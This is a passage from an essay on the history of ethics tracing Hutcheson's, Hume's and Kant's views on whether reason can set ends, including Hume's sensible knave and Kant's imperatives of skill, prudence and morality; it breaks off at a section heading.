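Hutcheson then distinguishes two things people may mean by the reason for an action. An *exciting* reason is a truth that moves someone to act. For example, a man who loves luxury is moved to pursue wealth by the truth that wealth buys pleasures. A *justifying* reason is a truth that makes us approve of an action. We approve of risking one's life in a just war because it helps to preserve honest fellow citizens, or shows public spirit. An action can have an exciting reason without a justifying one, since people often do things they don't approve of. Hutcheson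 argues that exciting reasons presuppose affections, his word for desires and similar attitudes, and that justifying reasons presuppose a moral sense, a natural tendency to approve of kindness.

Hutcheson's argument about exciting reasons is a regress. A selfish man who is asked why he wants wealth will say that it brings pleasure and ease. If he is then asked why he wants pleasure, he has no further truth to give. He could say that he has an instinct to seek his own happiness, but the instinct moves him, not the truth that he has it. Hutcheson compares this to rhubarb, which people then took as a medicine. The proposition that rhubarb strengthens the stomach is true, but the rhubarb itself produces the effect.

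An unselfish person's reasons also come to an end. He risks his life in war for the happiness of his country, and he serves his country because it is a valuable part of mankind, but he has no exciting reason for caring about the happiness of mankind. If every end needed a further exciting reason, people would want each thing for the sake of another without limit, so there must be an ultimate end that a person simply wants.

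Hutcheson tests this on the truths that rationalists offered as reasons for pursuing the public good. One was that the happiness of a hundred people is a greater sum than the happiness of one. He replies that this will not move someone who cares nothing for other people, just as knowing that a hundred stones are more than one will not make a man collect stones if he has no desire for heaps. Another was that God wills the public good. That moves people who want God's rewards or feel grateful to him as a benefactor, but both motives are affections.

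The regress shows that we can't justify every end as a means to something else, but it leaves open whether reason can reach an end in another way. Proofs in geometry also rest on axioms that are not themselves proved, and a follower of Clarke could say that we know by reason, without proof, that the public good is a fit end, just as we know that the whole is greater than its part. Hutcheson considers this reply in his second section. If an ultimate end is not fit *for* anything, he says, "fit" must stand for a simple idea, and simple ideas come from a sense. His answer depends on the theory, which he shared with John Locke, that reason only works on ideas it receives from elsewhere. A reader who rejects that theory can accept the regress and still think that reason sets some ends.

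Hutcheson also assumes that nobody can intend an end without desiring it. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the desire came first. On Tilley's reading, Burnet believed that reason can recommend an action and so produce a desire to do it.

Burnet's strongest point is that we judge our affections themselves to be good or bad, so we must have a prior standard. Hutcheson answers that the moral sense judges them, and that we cannot call the moral sense itself morally good, any more than we can call the sense of taste sweet. He then imagines someone whose moral sense approves of malice. That person and an ordinary person would each think the other's sense perverted. An observer with no moral sense could work out that the malicious person was likely to be less happy, but would not see that he was morally worse.

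Hutcheson's position on the intelligent but wicked person follows from this. He holds that someone acts reasonably if he forms true opinions about the effects of his actions and chooses whatever best satisfies his instincts. If a person had only selfish affections, harm to the public would not count against an action unless it also affected him. A kind person who knows how corn nourishes the body may teach people to farm, while a malicious person who knows about arsenic can use that knowledge to kill them. Hutcheson concludes that "Kind Affections with such Knowledge makes Heroes; malicious Affections, Villains."

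He therefore accepts the scope claim and the motivation claim. He also comes close to the naming claim when he says that the worst actions may be suited to their ends "and reasonable in that Sense". On his account, we ordinarily use "reasonable" as praise because we assume that everyone has kind affections and that serving the public is the best way to satisfy all our desires. We therefore conclude that a person who harms the public must have overlooked something.

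Reason still has a considerable role in Hutcheson's theory. By forming the idea of mankind as a whole, people can discover greater goods than they would otherwise have thought of, and a stronger desire for the greater good can then check a desire for a smaller one. Tilley reports Stephen Darwall's observation that the first part of Hutcheson's book gives practical reason more than an instrumental role, although even there reason cannot produce desires or actions by itself.

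Hutcheson did not think that limiting reason in this way left people selfish. He argued that Hobbes's theory cannot explain friendship, gratitude or compassion, in which people are not aware of calculating their own advantage. It also cannot explain why we admire generous actions from distant ages, which do us no good, but do not admire a man for finding treasure. He also thought the fraudster would probably be wrong about her own interests, because her moral sense would make her suffer remorse. This depends on her having the usual human affections, which Hutcheson believed God had given people for their happiness. Hume, whom he greatly influenced, later used a similar argument about reason without relying on God's purposes.

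## Hume's argument that reason serves the passions

David Hume agreed with Hutcheson that reason serves ends that come from elsewhere, and he tried to prove it by examining what reasoning can do. His *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) deals in turn with the understanding, the passions and morals. He later rewrote the part on morals as *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), often called the second *Enquiry*.

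In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume sets out to prove that reason alone can never motivate an action and can never oppose a passion in directing the will. By "passions" he means desires, aversions, hopes and fears as well as violent emotions such as rage. He is attacking the view, which he thinks underlies most moral philosophy, that reason and passion conflict and that people ought to follow reason. Suppose a doctor tells a man that smoking is destroying his lungs, and on the way home he badly wants a cigarette. Most people would call this a conflict between his reason and his passion, but Hume thinks this way of talking is imprecise.

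### Why reason alone moves nobody

Hume distinguishes two kinds of reasoning. Demonstrative reasoning traces relations between ideas, as in arithmetic. Probable reasoning uses experience to find out what causes what.

Hume argues that demonstrative reasoning never causes an action by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone to learn what sum will pay his debt, or buy as much at market, as all the separate items together. The arithmetic affects what he does only by improving his beliefs about causes and effects, so whether reason alone can cause an action depends on the other kind of reasoning, which concerns causes and effects directly.

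Probable reasoning matters to people only when they already care about something. A smoker who is afraid of struggling for breath at sixty hears from his doctor that cigarettes cause lung disease. His fear spreads from the disease to the cigarettes, and he begins to feel some aversion to them. If the doctor had blamed the damp in his house, he would have felt averse to the damp instead. Hume says that reasoning directs the impulse but does not supply it. Someone who was indifferent to both cigarettes and lung disease could learn that one causes the other and do nothing.

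Hume's second conclusion, that reason alone cannot oppose a passion, follows from his first, that reason alone cannot move anyone to act. If the smoker leaves the packet in his pocket, something has held back his craving. Whatever held it back would have moved him by itself if there had been no craving to overcome, so it cannot have been reason alone. Hume concludes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". The word "ought" is odd, since there is no need to forbid reason from doing what it cannot do. He probably means that moralists who call on reason to rule the passions are asking for something impossible.

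Hume says he hardly expects anyone to claim that demonstrative reasoning alone causes action, but on a common reading Clarke claims almost exactly that. Clarke thought we see what we owe a benefactor much as we see that two lines are equal, and that the will naturally follows this judgment. Hume's example of the merchant is no evidence against Clarke, because the merchant's sums are not about what anyone ought to do.

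In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, which opens the third book of the *Treatise*, Hume answers that knowing what virtue is differs from conforming the will to it. Clarke needs to show that seeing what is fitting *must* influence every well-disposed mind, including God's. But we learn what causes what only from experience, so nobody can know in advance that seeing what is fitting will influence every rational being.

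This is a good reply to Clarke's claim of certainty, but it also creates a problem for Hume. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* points out, his own theory of causation gives him no way to rule out in advance that some belief might produce a passion. Elsewhere in the *Treatise* he says that beliefs about future pleasure and pain do produce passions. A man who has never tasted a mango may start to want one when a friend tells him they are delicious. Hume can explain this by saying that people are built to want what they expect to enjoy. A follower of Clarke can answer that they are also built to want what they see to be fair.

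Hume accepts the motivation claim in the same form as Hobbes, which allows a new belief to produce a desire. His argument works better as a challenge than as a proof, since Clarke's side would have to answer it with an example of an action that no desire helped to cause.

### Why a passion cannot be false

Hume has another argument, which does not depend on whether reason can oppose a passion's impulse. The smoker's belief that there is a lighter in his coat represents the coat as containing one, and it is false if the pocket is empty. A passion, Hume says, is "an original existence", not a copy of anything. When he is angry, he no more refers to some other object than when he is thirsty, or sick, or "more than five foot high". Hume takes "contrary to reason" to mean false, and an idea is false when it disagrees with the thing it represents. Passions represent nothing, so they cannot be contrary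 to reason. In the third book he says the same of volitions and actions.

Hume's comparison of anger with height goes too far, because people are angry *at* somebody *for* something, while being tall is not about anything. But he could give up the comparison and keep most of the argument. An angry man's belief that his brother insulted him may be false, but his wish to hit back is not a further description of his brother. Similarly, when a smoker finds that the packet is empty, his craving is unsatisfied but not false.

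Clarke had said that to will an injustice is to will things to be what they are not. If Hume is right that willing doesn't describe anything, this cannot be literally true. But a follower of Clarke can drop the phrase and deny that reason deals only with truth and falsehood. A question is neither true nor false, yet it can be stupid to ask. Similarly, a wish to hurt an innocent man might be unreasonable because nothing about the man calls for it. Hume would probably say that a question is stupid only when it fails to serve the questioner's purpose. He may be right, but this reply assumes what he is trying to establish, the scope claim that reason cannot assess final ends. Hume's argument depends mostly on his definition of reason as the discovery of truth or falsehood, which Clarke had no need to accept.

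The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that interpreters still disagree about how to understand this argument and whether it is sound. Hume left it out of the second *Enquiry*. Millican (2023) suggests in *Hume* that Hume shortened his theoretical arguments about reason and moved them to an appendix in that work because he had realised that some were defective.

That appendix supports the scope claim differently, with a regress argument like Hutcheson's. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man answers that he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but he can't give any reason why he hates pain. He might also say that he needs his health for his work, his work for money and money for pleasure, but he can't give a reason for wanting pleasure either. Hume concludes that something must be desirable on its own account, because it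 agrees with human feeling.

The example favours Hume because nobody thinks a person needs a reason to hate pain. If the man had said that he exercised to have sore knees, and wanted sore knees for their own sake, we would go on asking him why. Hume can reply that we are merely puzzled by such an unusual taste, so the case doesn't refute him. But his regress, like Hutcheson's, doesn't show that all stopping points are equally reasonable.

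### When a passion is unreasonable

Hume allows people to call a passion unreasonable in two cases. In the first, the passion depends on a belief in something that does not exist, as when the smoker dreads a tumour he does not have. In the second, a person acting on a passion chooses means that will not achieve the end, as when the smoker changes to a milder brand, wrongly thinking that it will save his lungs. Even in these cases, Hume says, the judgement is unreasonable, strictly speaking, and not the passion.

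Hume adds that once people discover the mistake behind a passion, the passion gives way without a struggle. In his example, someone who longs for a fruit because he thinks it is delicious stops wanting it when he is convinced that it is not. This is often true of fruit but less true of fear, since many people who sincerely believe that flying is safe are still afraid on a plane.

Hume says that if a passion has neither fault, the understanding can neither justify nor condemn it. It is not contrary to reason, he writes, to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". Nor would it be contrary to reason for him to choose his own total ruin to save a complete stranger from the slightest uneasiness, or to prefer what he admits is his own lesser good to his greater good.

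The first example works only if the person is strange enough to mind a scratched finger but not annihilation. Someone who chose the end of the world to protect his finger would be making a mistake about means, because the finger would be destroyed too.

Writers often quote this example alone, which makes Hume sound like a defender of selfishness. But the man who ruins himself for a stranger is absurdly unselfish, and Hume treats him the same way. Hume's claim about preferring a lesser good conflicts with a more respectable view, that reason at least requires people to look after themselves. A smoker who agrees that he would be better off stopping, and then lights up, makes such a choice. Butler had said that a man who knowingly takes a bait that will ruin him acts against his nature. Hume finds choosing the lesser good no more extraordinary than a one-pound weight lifting a hundred pounds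 because of where it hangs.

Hume doesn't recommend any of these preferences. He can still call the first monstrous and the last foolish, since on his theory such words express how people feel about a character. Some scholars have gone further and concluded that he recognised no practical reason at all. Kong (2013) describes and rejects this reading in *Hume and Practical Reason*.

### Why morality does not come from reason alone

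Hume then applies his conclusion about motives to morals. He argues that moral opinions influence what people do, since otherwise nobody would take such trouble to teach them. Because reason alone cannot have this influence, he concludes that moral distinctions do not come from reason alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* calls this the Influence Argument.

The word "alone" causes a difficulty for Hume's argument. A rumour alone cannot empty a bank's vaults, because the customers have to panic first, but it can start the panic. Similarly, morality could come from reason alone even if morality moves people to act and reason alone does not. To rule this out, Hume needs the stronger premise that reasoning cannot even produce a passion that then produces an action, which his remarks about expected pleasure make hard for him to claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy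 raises a similar doubt, and adds that Hume does not support another assumption he seems to need, that moral opinions move people without help from any further passion.

Hume is more convincing when he asks Clarke's side for specifics. If we can demonstrate moral truths as we do truths in geometry, then virtue and vice must consist in relations. Hume knows of only four kinds of relation that can be demonstrated: resemblance, contrariety, degrees of a quality, and proportions of quantity or number. All four hold between inanimate things as well as between people. He imagines an oak whose seed grows into a sapling that eventually overtops and kills the parent tree. A child who murders a parent stands in the same relations, because in each case one thing gave existence to another, which then destroyed it, yet nobody blames the sapling. If someone objects that the child chose to kill, Hume answers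 that the choice causes the killing and doesn't alter the relations.

Clarke could fairly reject this description, because the parent looked after the child for years and the child knows it, whereas the oak did nothing comparable for the sapling. But Hume wants his opponents to name the relation that makes the murder wrong, and in the second *Enquiry* he makes this harder. An ungrateful person answers good will with ill will, which is a relation of contrariety. But someone who answers ill will with good will creates the same relation, and we often admire him. A rationalist can insist that the relations differ because the order is reversed. She would then have to explain, without appealing to anyone's feelings, why one order is bad and the other good.

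Hume also denies that vice is a matter of fact that reason could infer. Anyone who examines a wilful murder will find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but no vice, until he looks into himself and finds a feeling of disapproval. Hume compares virtue and vice to colours and sounds, which philosophers of his time regarded as perceptions in the mind. He then complains that writers on morality move from statements about what *is* to statements about what *ought* to be without explaining how the second follow from the first. Scholars have long disagreed about how much he meant to prove by this, but he was at least asking Clarke to supply the missing explanation.

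The second *Enquiry* also explains what is wrong with an intelligent person who does evil. Hume compares Oedipus, who killed Laius without knowing that he was his father, with the emperor Nero, who had his mother Agrippina killed. Nero knew who she was and all the circumstances, but revenge, fear or interest was stronger in him than humanity. We detest him because we have feelings against which he had hardened himself, not because we notice some relation that he missed. Aristotle thought that wickedness deceives people about what is best, but Hume's Nero is not deceived about anything, and greater intelligence would not have made him less dangerous to Agrippina.

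### What the slogan leaves out

Hume keeps much of what people ordinarily mean by being reasonable, though he often calls it something else. Millican thinks Hume's talent for aphorisms has encouraged readers to caricature him as saying that reason has no influence on how people should live.

Hume thinks some desires are as calm as reasoning, and he lists benevolence, resentment, the love of life, kindness to children, and a general appetite for good. People mistake these desires for reason because they cause so little disturbance. When a smoker leaves the packet in his pocket, the love of life has overcome his craving. Hume calls the prevalence of calm passions over violent ones "strength of mind", and considers it a virtue, though he says that nobody has it all the time. He therefore agrees with the moralists that people can resist temptation, and disagrees only in crediting calm passions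 rather than reason.

Hume can answer anyone who claims to have acted on reason alone by saying that they mistook a calm passion for reason, but this answer is suspiciously convenient. He says we know the calm passions more by their effects than by how they feel. If an action is the only evidence for the passion behind it, no action could count against his theory. A follower of Clarke could just as easily say that people mistake their perception of what is fitting for a calm desire.

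Learning facts also changes what people want. According to Hume, reason can excite a passion by informing us that a suitable object for it exists, as well as by showing us how to get what we want. Hume also gives reason a large part in moral judgement, because he thinks we approve of many qualities and actions for their usefulness, which reason has to discover. This is hardest in matters of justice, where repaying a rich man who will waste the money may do harm, while a general rule of repaying debts does a great deal of good. Hume says people need the arguments of lawyers and politicians, and the precedents of history, to settle which rules are best. Two people who disagree about a law may well want the same things and differ only over its effects.

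Hume also greatly admired practical intelligence. He uses "prudence" to mean the good judgement that enables someone to carry out a plan successfully, and in *Of natural abilities* he refuses to draw a sharp line between such abilities and the moral virtues. He thinks people esteem prudence mainly because it is useful to the person who has it. In his view, moralists separate natural abilities from virtues because rewards and punishments can make people act more honestly, but there is little use in punishing a man for being a fool, so lawmakers and preachers concentrated on what they could change. Ordinary people praise whatever pleases them and pay little attention to the distinction.

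Hume treats these qualities in the same way in the second *Enquiry*. In its sixth section, which Millican quotes, he says that a proper speed in business deserves praise, since people who are too slow never finish anything and those who are too fast rush into badly planned schemes. In his view, usefulness mainly determines the right amount.

In *Of some Verbal Disputes*, an appendix to the same book, Hume remarks that nobody, except as a joke, ever called someone a man of great virtue but "an egregious blockhead". He then reports what historians had said about three men whom Machiavelli also discussed. Livy credits Hannibal with great prudence in danger and other great virtues, then lists his inhuman cruelty and treachery. Guicciardini says that Pope Alexander VI had "admirable prudence", but that his vices far outweighed it. Polybius considers Agathocles the cruellest and most impious of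 tyrants, but still blames another historian for leaving out his great talents. Machiavelli could not decide whether to say that Agathocles had *virtù*. Hume avoids the problem by listing good and bad qualities separately, so the same man can have many of each.

Hume thinks that whether to call the abilities "virtues" or "talents" is only a verbal question, which brings him close to the naming claim. He uses "prudence" to praise the ability without approving of the ends it serves, so the word can apply to Alexander as well as to a good pope. Hume says that the ancient moralists agreed with him, and that the chapter titles of Aristotle's *Ethics* are enough to show that prudence counts as a virtue there. The text of those chapters supports him less, because Aristotle says in it that nobody can have practical wisdom without being good.

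Hume thinks that human beings are very much alike, although his three strange preferences may suggest that they could want anything at all. One reason is a mechanism he calls sympathy, by which one person comes to share another's feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how it works in the *Treatise*. When I see a surgeon's instruments laid out for somebody else's operation, I form ideas of his fear and pain. Because he resembles me, my mind connects these ideas with my very lively awareness of myself, which makes them livelier. For Hume, a feeling differs from the idea of it only in liveliness, so if my idea of his fear becomes lively enough, I feel afraid too. I sympathise more with people who are near me or like me. When I judge someone's character, I correct for this by imagining how it affects the people who deal with that person. Others do the same, so our judgements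 tend to agree.

In the conclusion of the second *Enquiry*, Hume says that everyone has "some particle of the dove" in them, along with the wolf and the serpent. This benevolence may be too weak to move a finger, but when nothing else is at stake, it makes us prefer what helps mankind to what harms it. People can build a shared language of praise and blame on it because the same things arouse it in everyone, whereas what satisfies one man's ambition doesn't satisfy another's. In the *Treatise*, Hume even says that no person in any nation has ever been completely without moral feeling, and that only disease or madness could destroy it.

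Although no rule of reason forbids anyone to prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger, Hume doesn't expect to meet such a person. His expectation depends entirely on what human beings happen to be like. He says that the human heart will never be wholly indifferent to the public good while it is "compounded of the same elements as at present". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, purely rational beings without feelings, if there are any, could not understand the difference between virtue and vice.

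### The sensible knave

Towards the end of the second *Enquiry*, Hume asks whether virtue is in everyone's interest. He thinks the answer is easy for most virtues. Temperance protects a person's health, good manners make him welcome, and kindness is pleasant in itself. The answer is harder for justice, by which he mainly means respecting property and keeping one's word. Society would collapse if nobody practised justice, but it will survive a single theft. A "sensible knave" may therefore think it wisest to observe the general rule of honesty and take advantage of all the exceptions.

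The knave resembles Hobbes's Foole, but Hume does not say that the knave must have miscalculated. Hume admits that it will be "a little difficult" to find an answer that convinces a man who thinks the knave's reasoning needs one. If that man feels no reluctance at the thought of villainy, he has lost a considerable motive to virtue, and we can expect him to act accordingly.

Hume nevertheless argues that honest people hate treachery too much for any profit to tempt them, and that they need peace of mind and a good opinion of themselves to be happy. Knaves often plan to cheat moderately and in secret, then meet a temptation too large to resist and lose their reputations for good. Even those who succeed are, he says, "the greatest dupes", because they give up the enjoyment of a good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

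Only Hume's point about temptation could worry a knave who lacks the usual feelings, and it mostly applies to knaves who are not very sensible. His other points describe what an honest person would lose by cheating. The woman with the fake investment fund may never have had that kind of peace of mind, in which case she hasn't given it up for money.

Millican thinks it is a sad fact that some people are beyond persuasion, but not an objection to Hume's theory. He also points to Hume's principle that our ideas copy what we have experienced, which implies that a selfish person can hardly imagine the pleasures of friendship. On this view, parents have excellent reasons to raise their children to care sincerely about others. A grown knave might do best to act as if he cared, in the hope that real concern would follow.

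Hume makes a similar point when he asks the reader to imagine choosing his own disposition from scratch. He says such a person would do well to choose benevolence, since it feels pleasant, leaves good memories and earns everybody's good will. But the knave already has a disposition, and Hume observes that people fail in their duty to society because they don't feel generous, not because they don't want to be.

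If the knave could learn to take pleasure in friendship and honest dealing, he has a false belief about his own happiness. He is then making a mistake in Hume's strict sense, and "dupe" is the right word for him. If he could not, he may have no false beliefs and may choose his means well, and other people can only dislike him and guard against being cheated.

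## Kant's three kinds of imperative: skill, prudence and morality

Hume thought that a knave who had no false beliefs and chose his means well did nothing contrary to reason. Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), accepts that much practical reasoning only finds means to ends that come from elsewhere, but denies that all of it does. He distinguishes rules of skill, which serve any end a person might have, from counsels of prudence, which serve the happiness that everyone wants. Commands of morality differ from both because they do not depend on any end the person already has.

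### What an imperative is

Kant defines the will as the ability to act on one's own idea of a law. Everything in nature happens according to laws, he says, but only a rational being has this ability. A stone falls without knowing anything about gravity, but a shopkeeper who saves her receipts because the tax rules require it is acting on a rule she has in mind. Working out what to do from a rule takes reasoning, so Kant concludes that the will is nothing other than practical reason.

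A being with a perfectly good will would always do what reason showed to be good. Kant thinks that God has such a will, and that "ought" does not apply to him because he already wills what is good. Human beings have inclinations that often conflict with reason. We may not know that an action is good, or we may know it and do something else. For us, a principle of reason is therefore a command, and Kant calls the formula of such a command an imperative.

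In a footnote, Kant distinguishes between acting *from* an interest and *taking* an interest in an action. Someone who learns to cook because he likes eating acts from an interest in the food, and reason supplies only the rule for getting it. Hume thought all action worked roughly like this. But Kant thinks a person can also take an interest in the action itself because of its principle, as when someone returns a lost wallet because it is right. If so, the motivation claim is false, since reason could move people without a prior inclination.

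Kant calls an imperative hypothetical if it presents an action as a means to something else a person wills or might will, and categorical if it presents the action as necessary in itself. "Light the oven at four" is hypothetical because it applies to a baker only if she wants bread by seven. Kant gives "You ought not to make a deceiving promise" as an example of a command that people usually take to be categorical.

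### The physician and the poisoner

Rules of skill tell people how to achieve some possible end. Kant says there are infinitely many of them, because anything a rational being could bring about is something somebody might want. Every science has a practical part made up of such rules. Kant says that a physician's precepts for making his patient healthy and a poisoner's precepts for making sure his victim dies are "to this extent of equal worth", since each set achieves its purpose perfectly.

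Suppose Kant's physician and poisoner both work with foxglove, which can help a failing heart in a small dose and can stop it in a larger one. Both need to know how strong the leaves are, how much the person taking it weighs and how quickly the drug acts, so they could use the same handbook.

Earlier authors said similar things about cleverness and false prudence, but most had a special word for the bad case. Aristotle called cleverness with a bad goal "knavery", and Hobbes called prudence with dishonest means "craft". Kant uses "skill" for both the physician's ability and the poisoner's, so he accepts the naming claim for this part of practical intelligence. He clearly accepts the possibility claim too.

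Kant does not accept the scope claim, although readers who see the example by itself may think he does. He says that whether the end is rational and good "is not the question here", which implies that someone could ask it elsewhere. He also complains that parents, who cannot know what ends their children will have, make them learn many things that might be useful for something. The parents are so anxious about this that they usually neglect to teach their children to judge what is worth wanting. This complaint would make little sense if people could not use reason to make that judgment.

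Kant had already limited the value of skill in the opening pages of *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (the title of Thomas Abbott's older translation), where he says that nothing is good without qualification except a good will. Intelligence, courage and self-control are usually good, but they can become extremely bad in someone whose will is not good. A villain's coolness makes him more dangerous and also "more abominable in our eyes". This applies to the poisoner, even though his precepts achieve their purpose as well as the physician's do.

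### Why whoever wills the end wills the means

Kant next asks how each kind of imperative is possible, meaning how it can bind the will, not how anyone could carry out the action. He thinks the answer is easy for rules of skill. Anyone who wills an end also wills the indispensable means within his power, so far as reason governs what he does.

The argument depends on the difference between willing and wishing. A man may wish that he could swim without doing anything about it. If he *wills* to learn, he regards swimming as something he will bring about, and so he already thinks of himself as doing something towards it. If he also knows that nobody learns to swim without getting into the water, then in fully willing to learn, he wills to get in. The imperative "You ought to get in" makes this explicit when he hesitates.

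Kant calls this connection *analytic*. An analytic statement, such as "All bachelors are unmarried," spells out what a concept already contains, while a *synthetic* statement adds something to the concept. Knowledge about means is synthetic. Kant's example is dividing a line exactly in half, which requires drawing two intersecting arcs from its ends. Nobody could discover this by thinking about what it is to want half a line. But if I know that this is the only way, and I fully will the result, it is analytic that I will the drawing of the arcs.

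The principle covers only indispensable means, so if the man could learn in either a lake or a pool, it doesn't require him to choose one over the other. He can also escape the requirement by giving up swimming. Kant therefore refuses to call hypothetical imperatives laws, since a law would still bind someone who changed his mind about what he wanted.

In *Imperativ, analytischer*, an entry in a German dictionary of Kant's terms, Schönecker (2015) says the claim that these imperatives are analytic is highly controversial. Imperatives prescribe actions, and it is unclear how a prescription can be analytic in Kant's sense. The man at the poolside raises further problems that Schönecker describes. If willing to swim includes willing to get wet, there seems to be nothing left to command, and a man who refuses to get wet has never willed to swim. If it includes this only in people who will *rationally*,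 Kant can allow that the man is irrational. But being rational here seems to mean obeying the command to will the means, so the argument may be circular.

Kant's phrase about reason governing a person's actions suggests that he would accept the risk of circularity. On that reading, the principle describes what a fully rational person does, and the imperative directs everyone else to do the same. This explains what the requirement is but doesn't derive it from anything more basic. Christine Korsgaard later used this gap to argue against purely instrumental theories of reason.

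Even so, Kant asks more of instrumental reason than Hume did. Hume thought people who choose bad means are unreasonable only because they have made a false judgement. The man at the poolside may have no false beliefs. He knows he has to get into the water and he still means to swim, yet he stays in his chair. Kant can say that the man is failing to do what reason requires, whereas Hume has to say that some other passion is stronger.

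### Two senses of prudence

Rules of skill apply only to people who happen to have the relevant end. Kant thinks happiness is the one end we can safely assume every human being has. In the first edition he said this end belonged to human nature. In the second, a year later, he changed "nature" to "essence" and added that we can presuppose the end *a priori*, or without checking by experience.

Prudence in the narrowest sense is skill in choosing the means to one's own greatest well-being. Its precepts are still hypothetical, because they recommend actions only as means to happiness. But nobody can easily escape them by giving up happiness as an end, the way the man in the deckchair can give up swimming.

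In another footnote, Kant distinguishes two senses of prudence. Worldly prudence is skill in influencing other people so as to use them for one's own aims. Private prudence is the insight to combine all these aims to one's own lasting advantage. Kant says that worldly prudence is valuable only because it serves private prudence, and that someone who has only the worldly sort is clever and sly but on the whole imprudent. The woman with the fake investment fund may be an example. She can get a cautious widower to hand over his savings in an afternoon, but if she spends the next ten years waiting for the auditor to call, her skill has not brought her lasting advantage.

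Aristotle and Aquinas would also have denied that she was prudent, but because her end was bad. In his footnote, Kant criticizes her only for failing to secure her own advantage. If she were perfectly happy, she would be prudent in both of his senses but no better a person. Abbott's version of the footnote, in Lumen Learning's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, translates worldly prudence as "knowledge of the world", which an admiring friend might say she had.

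### Why prudence can only advise

Kant says the precepts of prudence are less firm than those of skill, though both tell people to take the means to an end they have. They would be equally firm if anyone could form a definite idea of happiness, but although everyone wants to be happy, no one can say consistently what he really wants.

The difficulty comes from how much the idea of happiness includes. Kant understands happiness as a maximum of well-being in a person's present condition and in every future one, but its parts come from experience, which is always limited. A man might want riches, but they could bring him worry, envy and plots against him. Knowledge and insight might only show him more clearly the unavoidable evils he doesn't notice now, or give him new needs when his desires already keep him busy enough. A long life could turn out to be a long misery. Even health might not make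 him happier, because bodily weakness has often kept people from excesses that perfect health would have allowed. He would have to know everything to be certain what would make him happy.

Kant concludes that happiness is an ideal of the imagination and not of reason. We can learn from experience that diet, frugality, politeness and restraint promote well-being on average, so imperatives of prudence are counsels and not, strictly speaking, commands. A counsel also depends on what a person counts as part of his happiness, so advice about saving for a big house is no use to someone who would rather live on a boat.

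Part of this argument proves too much, because it also applies to skill. The physician can't be certain that foxglove will cure his patient, so if uncertain results turned commands into advice, medicine would contain very few commands. Kant's stronger point is that people don't know what they are aiming at. A physician can usually recognise a cure, but someone who has bought the house and feels flat may not know whether he wanted the wrong thing or has only had a bad month.

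Kant also sets a very high standard by asking for a maximum. A woman who wants a reasonably contented life doesn't need to know everything to see that she shouldn't start drinking at breakfast. She can judge only by probability, but Hobbes had already said that a bad bet is foolish even if it happens to succeed. Kant could accept this, since he says that experience supports such advice. But counsels of prudence can then be more binding than his word "advice" suggests, though they lack the necessity he requires of a law.

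### Whether reason was meant to make people happy

Earlier, in the first part of the book, Kant raises a more general doubt about using reason to pursue happiness. He assumes that every organ in a living thing is the one best suited to its purpose. If nature had intended a creature with reason and a will to be happy, it would have chosen very badly in leaving this to reason, because instinct would have selected both the ends and the means far more reliably. The creature might have had reason as an extra, to admire its good fortune, but not to guide its actions.

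As evidence, Kant says that the more a cultivated person deliberately pursues enjoyment, the further that person gets from real satisfaction. Many people who are practised in using reason come to feel what he calls *misology*, a hatred of reason. They add up what they gained from luxuries, and even from the sciences, and find that they mostly brought themselves more trouble. They come to envy ordinary people who live closer to instinct. Since reason influences the will but is bad at producing happiness, Kant concludes that its true purpose must be to produce a will that is good in itself.

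The premise about organs is hard to accept now. The human back is not the best possible design for walking upright, and natural selection gives us no reason to expect it to be. Instinct also seems a poor guide to new kinds of decisions, such as choosing a mortgage. And even if reason were bad at securing happiness, it wouldn't follow that reason was good at something else.

Kant's observation may well still be true of some people. Reason creates new wants as well as satisfying existing ones, because someone who learns what good wine tastes like has one more thing to miss. Hobbes and Hutcheson mostly assumed that reason is good at satisfying our desires, but Kant's misologists, people who have come to hate reason, have used it for that purpose for years and regret it.

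### The command of morality

Categorical imperatives are much harder to explain. Kant could show how a hypothetical imperative binds someone by pointing to an end the person already wills, but a categorical imperative cannot depend on a prior end. He calls it a synthetic *a priori* proposition because it connects an action with the will of a rational being without deriving the action from anything else the being wills, and without relying on experience.

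Kant admits that nobody can prove by example that there are any categorical imperatives. A man who keeps a burdensome promise may seem to act from duty alone, but he might secretly be afraid of disgrace, or of some danger he hasn't put into words. Experience shows only that we haven't noticed such a motive. Hobbes's farmer could send the silver to the raiders' chief without knowing whether he did it from honesty or from fear of his neighbours.

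The grammar of an imperative doesn't settle which kind it is either. "You ought not to make a deceiving promise" contains no "if", but it could be short for advice about keeping one's credit. In the same German dictionary, Wittwer reports a converse example from Lewis White Beck: "If you have made a promise, keep it." This contains an "if", but the condition is something the person has done, not something he wants. Beck concluded that a command could be hypothetical in form and still hold necessarily. Wittwer doubts that Kant was classifying sentences by their form at all, which seems right, since Kant always asks whether the command depends on an end.

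Kant thinks he can at least say what a categorical imperative would require. A hypothetical imperative has no content until somebody supplies the end. A categorical imperative has no such condition, so it can require only that a person's maxim, the principle he is acting on, be fit to be a law for everyone. Kant concludes that we should act only on maxims that we can at the same time will as universal laws.

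One of Kant's examples is a man who needs money and considers borrowing it with a promise to repay that he knows he can't keep. Kant concedes that the false promise might be compatible with the man's whole future welfare. Hobbes could not have conceded this to the Foole, because his reply to him depended on breaking a covenant being too risky. Kant asks instead what would happen if everyone in difficulty made such promises. Nobody would believe them, so the man could not get his loan that way.

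The test does not refer to the man's desires, so it gives Kant a way to reject the scope claim. But it matters only if there is a categorical imperative, and he acknowledges that he has not yet shown this, leaving it for the last part of the book. He also does not address whether a being could have skill and prudence but no moral reason, a possibility he considered in later works.

Allen Wood, who translated Kant's text, suggests in a note that the three kinds of imperative may also differ in weight. On this reading, a command of morality overrides a counsel of prudence, which in turn overrides a rule of skill. The borrower should then refuse to lie even if lying would make him happy, and a man who could become a superb poker player only by ruining his health should not try to become one.

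### Kant's change of mind

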